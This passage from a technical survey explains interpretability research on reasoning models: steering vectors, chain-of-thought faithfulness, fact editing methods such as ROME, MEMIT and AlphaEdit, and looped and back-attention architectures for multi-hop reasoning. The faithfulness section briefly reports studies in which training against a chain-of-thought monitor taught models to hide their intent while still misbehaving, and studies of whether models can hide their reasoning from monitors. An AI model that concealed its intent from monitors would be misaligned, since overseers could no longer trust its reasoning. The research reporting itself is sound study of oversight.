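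Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write long chains of thought before they answer. Some learn this through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct final answers. Others learn it through distillation, by imitating reasoning that another model has written. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models distilled from R1 with five ordinary ones. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer on average, while the ordinary ones wrote 14.4. The distilled models also expressed uncertainty and backtracked (dropped one approach and tried another) more often.

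For each behaviour, the researchers computed a steering vector:

u = average hidden state where the behaviour occurs − average hidden state over all reasoning

They included the token just before the behaviour starts, because the computation that triggers the switch may happen there. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or testing examples made that behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. This shows that the directions influence how the model reasons, but a model that backtracks more often doesn't necessarily reach better answers.

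Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested whether the direction for backtracking exists before the reasoning training. They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it distilled from R1, and computed a vector from each, using tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking. The two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). The vector from the ordinary Llama made the distilled model write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, although it doesn't directly promote such words. Neither vector had this effect on the ordinary Llama. Distillation therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

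The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Adding random noise also produced somewhat more "Wait"s, though fewer than adding the vector did.

### New mechanisms or better timing

The most ambitious attempt to separate what a reasoning model can do from when it does it comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. For nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model, they built a hybrid:

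1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, training finds a steering vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next word.
3. The base model writes the solution. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's hidden state, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model.

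They measured

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is accuracy on mathematics problems. Averaged over three sets of problems, the hybrids recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distilled ones. The fairest comparison is between two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, where the figures were about 68 and 20 percent. The hybrids for the models trained by reinforcement learning steered only 5 to 12 percent of tokens.

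Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Controls on two of the pairs support the claim about reinforcement learning. Recovery fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent when they picked the categories at random, and below zero when they used random directions. But the base model doesn't reason well by itself, because the reasoning model chooses where and how to steer it throughout. The claim about distillation is less certain, since the low recovery for distilled models may only mean that a dozen vectors can't represent what those models learned.

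Both this study and that of Ward and colleagues examined the Llama model distilled from R1. Its hybrid recovered essentially nothing, although its backtracking reuses a direction from the base model. Both results make sense if distillation builds new connections that use existing representations. On this account, the base model has the direction but lacks the circuit that turns it into backtracking, so steering the base model along that direction doesn't make it backtrack.

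Attention heads show a similar difference between training methods. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after training. Training a model to imitate written reasoning added many heads to the circuits, and most of them remained until the end of training. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, added fewer heads, and these entered and left the circuits as the reward rose and fell.

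It is less clear that the new heads improve reasoning. Removing some of them from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 percent. Removing them from the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the first change amounts to one problem and the second to four. Park and colleagues suggest that some new heads interfere with the model's reasoning, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

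### Which sentences matter most

Some sentences in a long chain of thought probably affect the rest more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan and colleagues, proposed ways to find the influential ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies one of these methods, which uses particular attention heads called receiver heads. A sentence's broadcasting score is the attention it receives through these heads from sentences several steps later. The paper calculates the scores for reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and a second model sorts the sentences by type.

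Many of the high-scoring sentences contain plans for the next steps or comments on progress, but no new facts or calculations. A sentence such as "Let me check this with a smaller case" might therefore shape more of the later text than the arithmetic that follows. However, the score measures attention, and a head can attend strongly to a sentence that has little effect on the answer. A direct test would change the sentence, let the model continue, and measure how often the answer changes.

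### Does the text show how the model got its answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation that led to the answer. The experiments on hidden computation suggest three ways it can be unfaithful.

The model may compute an answer differently from the way it writes it out. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had computed the sum another way, though it wrote this explanation after answering. The copying task shows that a model can also do a separate calculation silently while it writes, at least when told to.

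A model may reach its answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 produced 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers before it wrote anything. Any steps it then wrote out would be correct but unnecessary for reaching the answer. Even Zhang and colleagues' small models worked ahead when their training examples skipped some steps. A probe could then read the next three states from a single token.

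*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports behavioural tests in which the prompt included solutions. Performance depended more on whether the final answer was visible than on the reasoning text. The paper concludes that much apparent reasoning may be justification after the fact. But copying a visible answer is easier than finding one, so the tests are weak evidence of what a model does when it has to solve the problem itself.

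A model may also correct an error without mentioning it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a false state as the most recent one in the written steps, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7 percent, so the model relied almost completely on what was written. Training on examples with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6 percent. A probe could then read the true previous state from the hidden states, even though the text gave a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the true state from its earlier hidden states. Whether this kind of model follows its written steps or overrides them can therefore depend on its training data.

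To measure faithfulness in large models, researchers often insert a hint into a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned such hints at rates often below 20 percent, though much higher in some settings. Newer models may behave differently. Brauer and colleagues also cite work by Baker and colleagues showing that strong training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

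Despite these results, written steps do improve answers on some tasks. Pan and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, in which chains of thought helped a lot in mathematics and symbolic logic but little elsewhere, and sometimes hurt performance. This is consistent with the text mattering most when a problem needs many steps in sequence. Without written steps, every model that Greenblatt tested performed at or near chance on four-hop questions.

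When a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, at least some of the computation has to pass through the text. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor on such problems unless they get considerable help. Even when the text includes a necessary step, it may leave out other influences on the answer, such as a hint. The rise in Greenblatt's two-hop scores also shows that fewer problems require written reasoning as models improve.

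## Editing facts in a model's weights

Most of the interventions described so far change a model's activity for a single prompt. Model editing changes the weights, so its effects last. For example, an edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome from then on. Researchers hope to use editing to correct false or outdated answers without retraining the whole model. Editing also tests editable localization, because if a fact is stored in one layer, changing that layer should work better than changing another.

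### Rewriting one fact

After their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix in one middle MLP layer. This matrix, W, turns the layer's neuron activations into its output. ROME treats W as a memory in which the full list of neuron activations, k, is the key and the output, Wk = v, is the value. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it takes three steps:

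1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the neuron activations at the last token. This gives the subject's key, k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model predict "Rome" when it replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.
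3. Replace W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk* = v*.

Many matrices meet the last condition. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys k(i), by minimising Σ ‖(Ŵ − W) k(i)‖². Let C = Σ k(i) k(i)ᵀ, which measures how heavily the other keys use each direction. Adding the condition with a Lagrange multiplier Λ and setting the derivative to zero gives

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ

Solving for Ŵ, and choosing Λ so that Ŵk* = v*, gives the edit:

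Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

For a small example, let keys have two coordinates and values only one, and let W = (2, 0). Of ten other keys, nine are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The subject's key is (1, 1), which gives 2 and should give 7. Then C⁻¹k* = (1/9, 1), k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 10/9, and Λ = 5 / (10/9) = 4.5. The new matrix is

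(2, 0) + 4.5 · (1/9, 1) = (2.5, 4.5)

The edited matrix gives 7 for the subject, as required. The output for the common key rises only from 2 to 2.5, while the output for the rare key rises from 0 to 4.5. Splitting the change evenly, without using C, would have given the matrix (4.5, 2.5) and raised the output for the common key from 2 to 4.5. ROME therefore changes the matrix less in the directions that other keys use most and more in the ones they rarely use.

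### How researchers test an edit

Changing the answer to one prompt is easy, so researchers also test what else changed:

- Success: the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Rewording: it also gives the new answer when the question is phrased differently.
- Unrelated facts: its answers about other subjects stay the same.
- Logical consequences: facts that follow from the new one change too, such as the country the Eiffel Tower is in.
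- Many edits in sequence: the earlier edits and the model's general abilities survive the later ones.

Meng and colleagues' CounterFact benchmark covers the first three with 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. To test unrelated facts, the benchmark uses similar subjects with the same true answer, such as other places in Paris, and checks that this answer stays more probable than the new one. If neither answer is consistently more probable after editing, the model would therefore score about 50 percent on all three tests.

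After single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 percent on the edited fact, 96 percent on rewordings of it and 75 percent on unrelated facts, on which the unedited model scored 78 percent. Fine-tuning one layer on the new statement scored 100 percent on the edited fact and 88 percent on rewordings, but 40 percent on unrelated facts, because the model often gave the new answer for other subjects too.

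Good scores don't guarantee that the model stays accurate about other facts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model associates with "Space Needle" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training.

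### Thousands of edits

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between the desired and current outputs in a matrix R. It then changes W by

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old associations. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force each new key to produce exactly the desired value. It accepts small errors on the new facts in exchange for less damage to the old ones.

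MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the hidden state that the subject should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies one sixth of the difference between the current state and this target, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer therefore needs only a small change. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each change affects the layers above it.

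After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 99 percent on the edits themselves, 89 percent on reworded prompts and 74 percent on unrelated facts, down from 84 percent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 50 percent on all three, the score a model with no preference would get. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99 percent of the edits, but the model could no longer write normal text.

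MEMIT made these edits in one batch, but a model that needs regular corrections would have to be edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated editing with either ROME or MEMIT eventually ruins a model. The model gradually forgets unrelated facts at first, and then its performance collapses. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

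AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent this by restricting where W can change. The researchers collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. They then build a projection matrix P that keeps only those directions, so that PK₀ is approximately zero. A change of the form ΔP leaves the outputs for the preserved keys almost the same, because

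(W + ΔP) K₀ ≈ WK₀

Suppose all the other keys in the small example were (1, 0). P would then keep only the second coordinate, so the edit would turn (2, 0) into (2, 5). The subject's key would give 7, and the output for (1, 0) would stay at exactly 2. The full method also penalises large changes and changes to the results of earlier edits.

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 99 percent on the edited facts, 94 percent on rewordings of them and 68 percent on unrelated facts, while MEMIT scored 66, 65 and 52 percent. AlphaEdit's score on unrelated facts was still well below the unedited model's 89 percent. Its projection protects only the directions covered by the sample of Wikipedia facts, and only approximately.

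Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, confirmed these figures and then kept editing. The success rates were:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99 percent | 49 percent | 69 percent |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 percent | 48 percent | 48 percent |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 percent | 49 percent | 48 percent |
| GPT-J | 100 percent | 48 percent | 98 percent |

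At 5,000 edits, all four models also scored about 50 percent on reworded prompts and unrelated facts, so the damage was not limited to the edited facts. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, since further edits should not repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out a fault in the evaluation, which would also cast doubt on the scores at 5,000 edits. However, other tests also show a general decline. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

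AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, it succeeded on nearly 100 percent of facts in Qwen2.5-3B but on only 49 percent in Phi-3 and 45 percent in Gemma 2. Gemma rescales each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that a change to W passes directly into the stream. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this explains Gemma's low score, but they did not test a corrected version.

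### Consequences that don't follow

Suppose an edit changes which team a footballer plays for. The model should now name a different league and coach, but the player's nationality should stay the same. A benchmark called RippleEdits tests such ripple effects. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, used it to compare existing methods with their own, JNO. In Llama 3 8B, with 839 requested edits, the scores in percent were:

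| Test | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96 | 95 | 99 | 96 |
| Facts that follow logically | 54 | 58 | 61 | 72 |
| Questions that combine the new fact with others | 37 | 39 | 43 | 58 |
| The new fact under another name for the subject | 58 | 61 | 63 | 73 |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | 36 | 44 | 56 | 72 |
| Other correct answers to the same question survive | 36 | 38 | 41 | 64 |

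The established methods almost always changed the requested fact, but they often failed to update related facts and changed others that should have stayed the same, even though Huang and colleagues also gave them related facts to edit. JNO computes the new values for a fact and its neighbours together, and limits changes whose keys resemble those of facts to be preserved. It also skips edits that seem likely to fail, about 4 percent of the total, and these count against it in the table. It improves every score except the first but still gets more than a quarter of the consequences wrong.

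In some models, an edit can fail to change even the requested fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used RippleEdits to test a version of MEMIT on models that write by filling in masked words. The requested change often failed because most of the names in the test take up several tokens.

Multi-hop questions show the gap most clearly. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with two sets of facts. MQuAKE-CF contains implausible changes, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan. FictBio contains realistic ones, such as a company appointing a new chief executive. When the model had to answer without written reasoning, the scores in percent were:

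| Method | MQuAKE-CF: edited fact | MQuAKE-CF: reworded | MQuAKE-CF: neighbouring facts | MQuAKE-CF: multi-hop | FictBio: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 78 | 53 | 70 | 12 | 3 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 65 | 75 | 13 | 4 |
| AlphaEdit | 98 | 72 | 76 | 18 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 100 | 53 | 24 | 87 |
| Training on multi-hop questions | 99 | 97 | 83 | 89 | 94 |

The way these edits work may partly explain the low multi-hop scores. An edit to John Lennon's spouse takes effect when the edited layer receives the key for "John Lennon". Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model may identify Lennon only after that layer, which can also happen without any edit. If the edited fact comes first in the chain, the edit was optimised to produce the new answer's name, which may not give later layers what they need to look up further facts about that answer.

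Writing out the reasoning made AlphaEdit worse at recalling the edited fact, with accuracy on MQuAKE-CF falling from 98 to 36 percent, even though it should solve the first problem by putting the name in the text. Multi-hop accuracy also fell slightly, to 14 percent. These drops fit the evidence that models use partly different components for the same fact in different formats, so an edit made for short completions may miss the components used in longer reasoning. Another possible cause is that an implausible edit conflicts with the model's other knowledge. In one example, a model that Gao and colleagues had trained on answers alone recalled an invented marriage, labeled it fictional and went back to the original fact.

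### Causal tracing doesn't show where to edit

Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME and MEMIT by averaging causal tracing results over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing can also show where to edit a particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, measured the tracing effect at each layer, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They measured success as

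rewrite score = [p(after) − p(before)] / [1 − p(before)]

where p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing these facts in the usual layers still worked.

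This result is partly due to ROME working well at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the conclusion also held when edits were scored on reworded prompts and unrelated facts, and when the experiment was repeated with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localization method that sets activations to zero.

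Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply the wrong test. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other goals with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning:

- restoring the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject
- erasing the true answer
- making the true answer more probable
- making the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject

The last goal copies the set-up of causal tracing, and it was the only one for which tracing results had a clear positive relationship with editing success. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. Tracing was of almost no use for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should help most.

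Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact even though only some of them do. An edit in one layer can then override what other layers add to the residual stream. One difficulty they note is that layers are not freely interchangeable, because later layers depend on receiving the right input. They also argue that tracing shows which hidden states carry the information on a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

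In June 2026, Hochman and colleagues proposed another explanation: an edit may work because it changes a necessary stage in processing the subject, whether or not the fact is stored there. This would explain why a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. It fits less well with ROME's success even at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, because in the two models they studied, the attribute was usually ready within the first third of the layers. Overriding seems a better explanation for such late edits.

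Causal tracing can still help choose which token to edit. Its average results pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. But ROME's success in middle MLP layers can't confirm that facts are stored there, because edits to many other layers also succeed.

### Fine-tuning, prompts and retrieval

Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing where a fact is stored, because training can adjust weights throughout the model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning beat all three editing methods on multi-hop questions, by a small margin for implausible changes and a very large one for realistic updates. It damaged neighbouring facts more than AlphaEdit did when the changes were implausible, but slightly less when they were realistic.

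Fine-tuning does much worse when a question needs more than one new fact. Its accuracy fell from 87 to 36 percent on FictBio questions that combined two or three new facts. Dai, Rao and colleagues investigated this failure in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026). They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts, few of which the models already knew. For example, a model might learn that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets this gene, and then be asked which drug targets the gene active in embryos.

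The models recalled at least 97 percent of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of these chained questions. They correctly answered 77 to 98 percent of questions that asked what two entities have in common. The answer to such a question is usually also the answer to one of the memorised facts.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the missing information was present in the model by copying the first entity's hidden state from one layer to another while the model processed the same question. This method resembles the back-patching that Biran and colleagues used on two-hop questions. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent. As with back-patching, these figures are upper limits, but the gains were much larger than those from control changes to the hidden states. The models had therefore stored usable information where their normal computation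 didn't reach it.

Dai and colleagues also followed two facts through training. When the model first memorised each fact, its hidden state could help answer the chained question only after being moved to another layer. Further training made the move unnecessary for one fact. For the other, progress stopped before that point, probably because the model already answered the training question correctly and the remaining error was too small to cause further changes. They therefore added a training objective that makes the entity's state in a middle layer resemble its state in a deeper one. This improved chaining in all four models they tested and nearly doubled it in Qwen2.5, without reducing recall.

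Gao and colleagues changed the training questions instead. They gave the model a short background story about each new fact, had it write and answer multi-hop questions, and trained a copy to give the same answers without seeing the story. The last row of the table above shows the results. On questions that combined several new facts from FictBio, accuracy was 72 percent without written reasoning and 99 percent with it. So a model can reason with new facts stored in its weights if training requires it to use them.

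The simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt. Retrieval automates this by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to each question. The weights don't change, so other knowledge stays intact, and removing a passage undoes the correction. The fact is also available from the first layer on, which may be why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine two invented facts when both appeared in the prompt.

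This approach requires the system to find the right passage for every question, and each passage makes the prompt longer. The model may also treat a passage as unreliable. When Gao and colleagues put a bare statement in the prompt instead of a story, the model's reasoning sometimes treated the statement as a user's claim that it had to accept even though it conflicted with reality.

Editing has no clear advantage in speed either. The original version of MEMIT took 7.4 hours to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes, though MEMIT could do much of its work in parallel. Editing remains mainly a research tool. The studies described here tested it on benchmarks, and none reports its use in a deployed product. Its most plausible practical use is making a few isolated corrections that a developer can check individually for side effects. Retrieval or further training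 is safer for facts that change often or that a model has to reason with.

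## Changing architecture and training to improve multi-step reasoning

Editing can add a fact to a model, but many reasoning failures occur even when the model already stores every fact it needs. To fix these failures, researchers have to change how the model passes the result of one step to the next. Some of their changes came directly from studying models' internals, while others were developed mostly without such research.

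### Finding out why the second step fails

Zhang and colleagues provide the most complete example of finding the cause of a reasoning failure and then fixing it. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions that drew on only 95 percent of those facts. As described earlier, the model learned to use the remaining facts as the first step of a question, but never as the second.

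To answer "Imagine, performer, spouse", the model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon to Yoko Ono. With the logit lens, the researchers could read the bridge entity, Lennon, at "performer" by layer 5. The answer began to appear at "spouse" after that layer, so layers 6 to 8 have to carry out the second step.

The swap of bridge-entity states described earlier tested whether the first step produces a state those layers can use. The inserted state for Lennon came from another fact, such as "Julian Lennon, father". Zhang and colleagues also replaced the state at "spouse" with one from a question with a different answer, so the model couldn't rely on an answer already stored there. Late in training, the swap usually worked even when the inserted state came from an unpractised fact, so the fault had to lie in the second step.

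The next test looked at what the upper layers do with a single fact. For each layer l, the researchers looked for a matrix W such that

h(last) ≈ W h(l)

where h(l) is the hidden state at the relation's token. They fitted W on some facts and tested it on others. From layer 5 on, the fit was nearly perfect for single facts, but at layer 5 it was much worse for two-hop questions. This supports the explanation that a fact learned on its own gives the upper layers practice only at translating an answer into an output, not at finding it.

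Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 to test which information the upper layers need, since a good linear fit doesn't show this. Stopping the relation from attending to the subject had only a minor effect on single facts, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero when the second relation couldn't attend to the first.

### Two repairs

Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the facts those layers had not practised. For each fact, they fed the layer-5 states for the subject and the relation into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

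The resulting gain in accuracy is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the extra training supplied only the skill thought to be missing. It took less than an hour, after 263 hours of ordinary training. But this method requires knowing which facts the model needs to practice using and at which layer the first reasoning step ends. Both would be hard to determine for a large model trained on web text.

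The other repair is a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once. Here, layers 5 to 8 had the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so anything the model learned to look up on the first pass was also available on the second. This works only if the state for Lennon after the first pass resembles the state the model computes from his written name. Training produced this resemblance, giving the bridge entity's state at layer 5 a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the written entity's state at layer 1, compared with about 0 in the ordinary model.

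The table shows accuracy in percent, depending on which of the two facts the model had practised. The real text consists of questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts.

| Model and data | Both practised | Only the second | Only the first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-style, invented facts | 100 | over 80 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Looped GPT-style, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
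| Looped Llama-style, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| Looped GPT-style, real text | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Looped Llama-style, real text | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The last two rows don't show how much of the success comes from looping, because there is no ordinary model trained on the same real text for comparison. Size also matters. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report about 60 percent for an eight-layer looped model when neither fact is practised, and only about 10 percent for a four-layer version, so the 84 percent may come from a deeper model.

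### Looping without the full diagnosis

Four months earlier, *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) had shown that looping fixes this failure, using the same numbers of entities, facts and training questions. A block of four layers, run twice, learned to combine two unpractised facts, but an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, never did.

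The experiment was motivated by the earlier finding that later layers can't use a fact stored only in early ones, but the gain didn't depend on the patching and linear-map tests. Researchers had also been building looped transformers for other reasons since at least 2019. The later tests added an explanation of why looping works, and the direct repair of the upper layers.

Looping can also help models follow chains longer than any in their training data. Kohli and colleagues achieved this by training models on short chains and then letting them run more loops when answering, but too many loops made the predictions worse.

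The best evidence at a larger scale is mixed. Kohli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues that trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. These models were better suited to reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but worse at memorising and at predicting text. The weaker memorisation fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can store, because a looped model has fewer distinct weights. *DiscoLoop* (2026) finds that a plain looped model still combines facts imperfectly, particularly outside its training distribution. It tests whether the model combines facts better when the bridge entity's state is made more like the vector for its written name.

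### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

Zhang and colleagues trained their looped models from scratch, whereas Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, designed a connection that researchers can add to an existing model. They first tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. The model preferred the right answer 52 percent of the time and the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother Maria, 42 percent of the time.

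In these failures, the upper layers at "mother" had an unusually strong influence on the answer. These layers process "mother" before "spouse" appears, so they prepare to output "Maria", just as they would for "Mozart's mother is". If the last token copies this state only at layer 28, few layers remain to find Maria's spouse, Leopold, and the copying mainly makes "Maria" a more likely answer.

Back attention makes the state available earlier. The model first runs normally and stores its hidden states. Then a low layer attends to the stored states of higher layers:

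B = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q is computed from the low layer's states, and K and V from the higher layers' states, each with its own trained matrix. The vectors in Q and K have length d. The model multiplies the result by another trained matrix, adds it to the low layer's input and runs the layers again. The method resembles back-patching, but it learns which states to move instead of trying every combination with the answer already known. In the Mozart example, the last token drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as expected from the diagnosis.

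Yu and colleagues inserted a back-attention module at layer 6 in each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose by 30 to 36 percentage points in every model, and in Llama 3.1 8B it went from 8.8 to 42.7 percent. That model's average accuracy on five sets of reasoning and arithmetic problems rose from 46.9 to 77.0 percent.

However, these figures compare a model trained for the task with one that was not. Training a similar number of weights elsewhere in the model might have produced much of the gain, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also chose layer 6 by trying each layer on sums of three numbers, not by using their analysis of the Mozart questions.

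A fairer test used small models trained from scratch on addition. A one-layer model got 83.8 percent right and a two-layer model got 92.5 percent. A one-layer model with back attention got 93.8 percent, with 57 percent as many weights as the two-layer model. But back attention runs the single layer twice, so the improvement may come from the extra pass, as in a looped model.

### Editing the attention layer

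*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CREME, a method that edits the weights of one attention layer without changing the architecture. When asked for the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, Llama 2 7B answered "France", although Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, was American. In failures like this, the logit lens showed the bridge entity (here, Poe) only weakly, too late or not at all.

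To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the model on the two-hop question and on a second question that names Poe. They copied one component's output at a time from the second run into the first. Copying the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 raised the probability of the right answer most. CREME then edits that layer's output matrix with the same formula as ROME. The key is the matrix's input on the two-hop question, and the value is its output on the question that names Poe. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right answer became more probable than the model's original wrong answer. Memory Injection, one of the baselines, adds the bridge entity directly to the hidden state.

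| Method | Llama 2 7B: edited question | Llama 2 7B: reworded | OpenAlpaca 3B: edited question | OpenAlpaca 3B: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 59.5 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Memory Injection | 63.0 | 40.3 | 58.7 | 43.8 |
| CREME | 87.5 | 52.9 | 95.3 | 70.5 |

This is a lenient test. The unedited models passed it on nearly 60 percent of the questions, even though the researchers chose questions that the models had answered wrongly. More convincingly, the edit also helped with other questions that share the first step, such as which city Dupin's creator died in.

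Causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layers to edit with ROME, whereas the best layers to edit with CREME matched those that the copying experiment had identified. This match is partly to be expected, because the copying experiment inserts the same output that the edit later makes permanent. CREME also needs someone to supply the bridge entity for each correction, and nobody has shown that it works on models larger than 7 billion parameters.

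### Adding inferred facts to the training data

The research on grokking suggests changing the data instead, by adding inferred facts until chaining becomes more efficient than memorising. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried this in *Grokking in the Wild*, using questions based on Wikipedia. Their dataset had only about 0.5 inferred facts per separate fact, whereas earlier experiments had needed a ratio of about 3.6 for even slow grokking.

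Sparse data limit the ratio of n-step inferences to separate facts. If each entity has b facts on average and the links are random, the ratio can't exceed about bⁿ⁻¹. With two facts per entity, the limit for two-step questions is 2. Abramov and colleagues therefore had a language model write more facts and questions, which raised the ratio to 8 for comparisons ("Are these two places in the same country?") and 6.25 for chained questions. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch.

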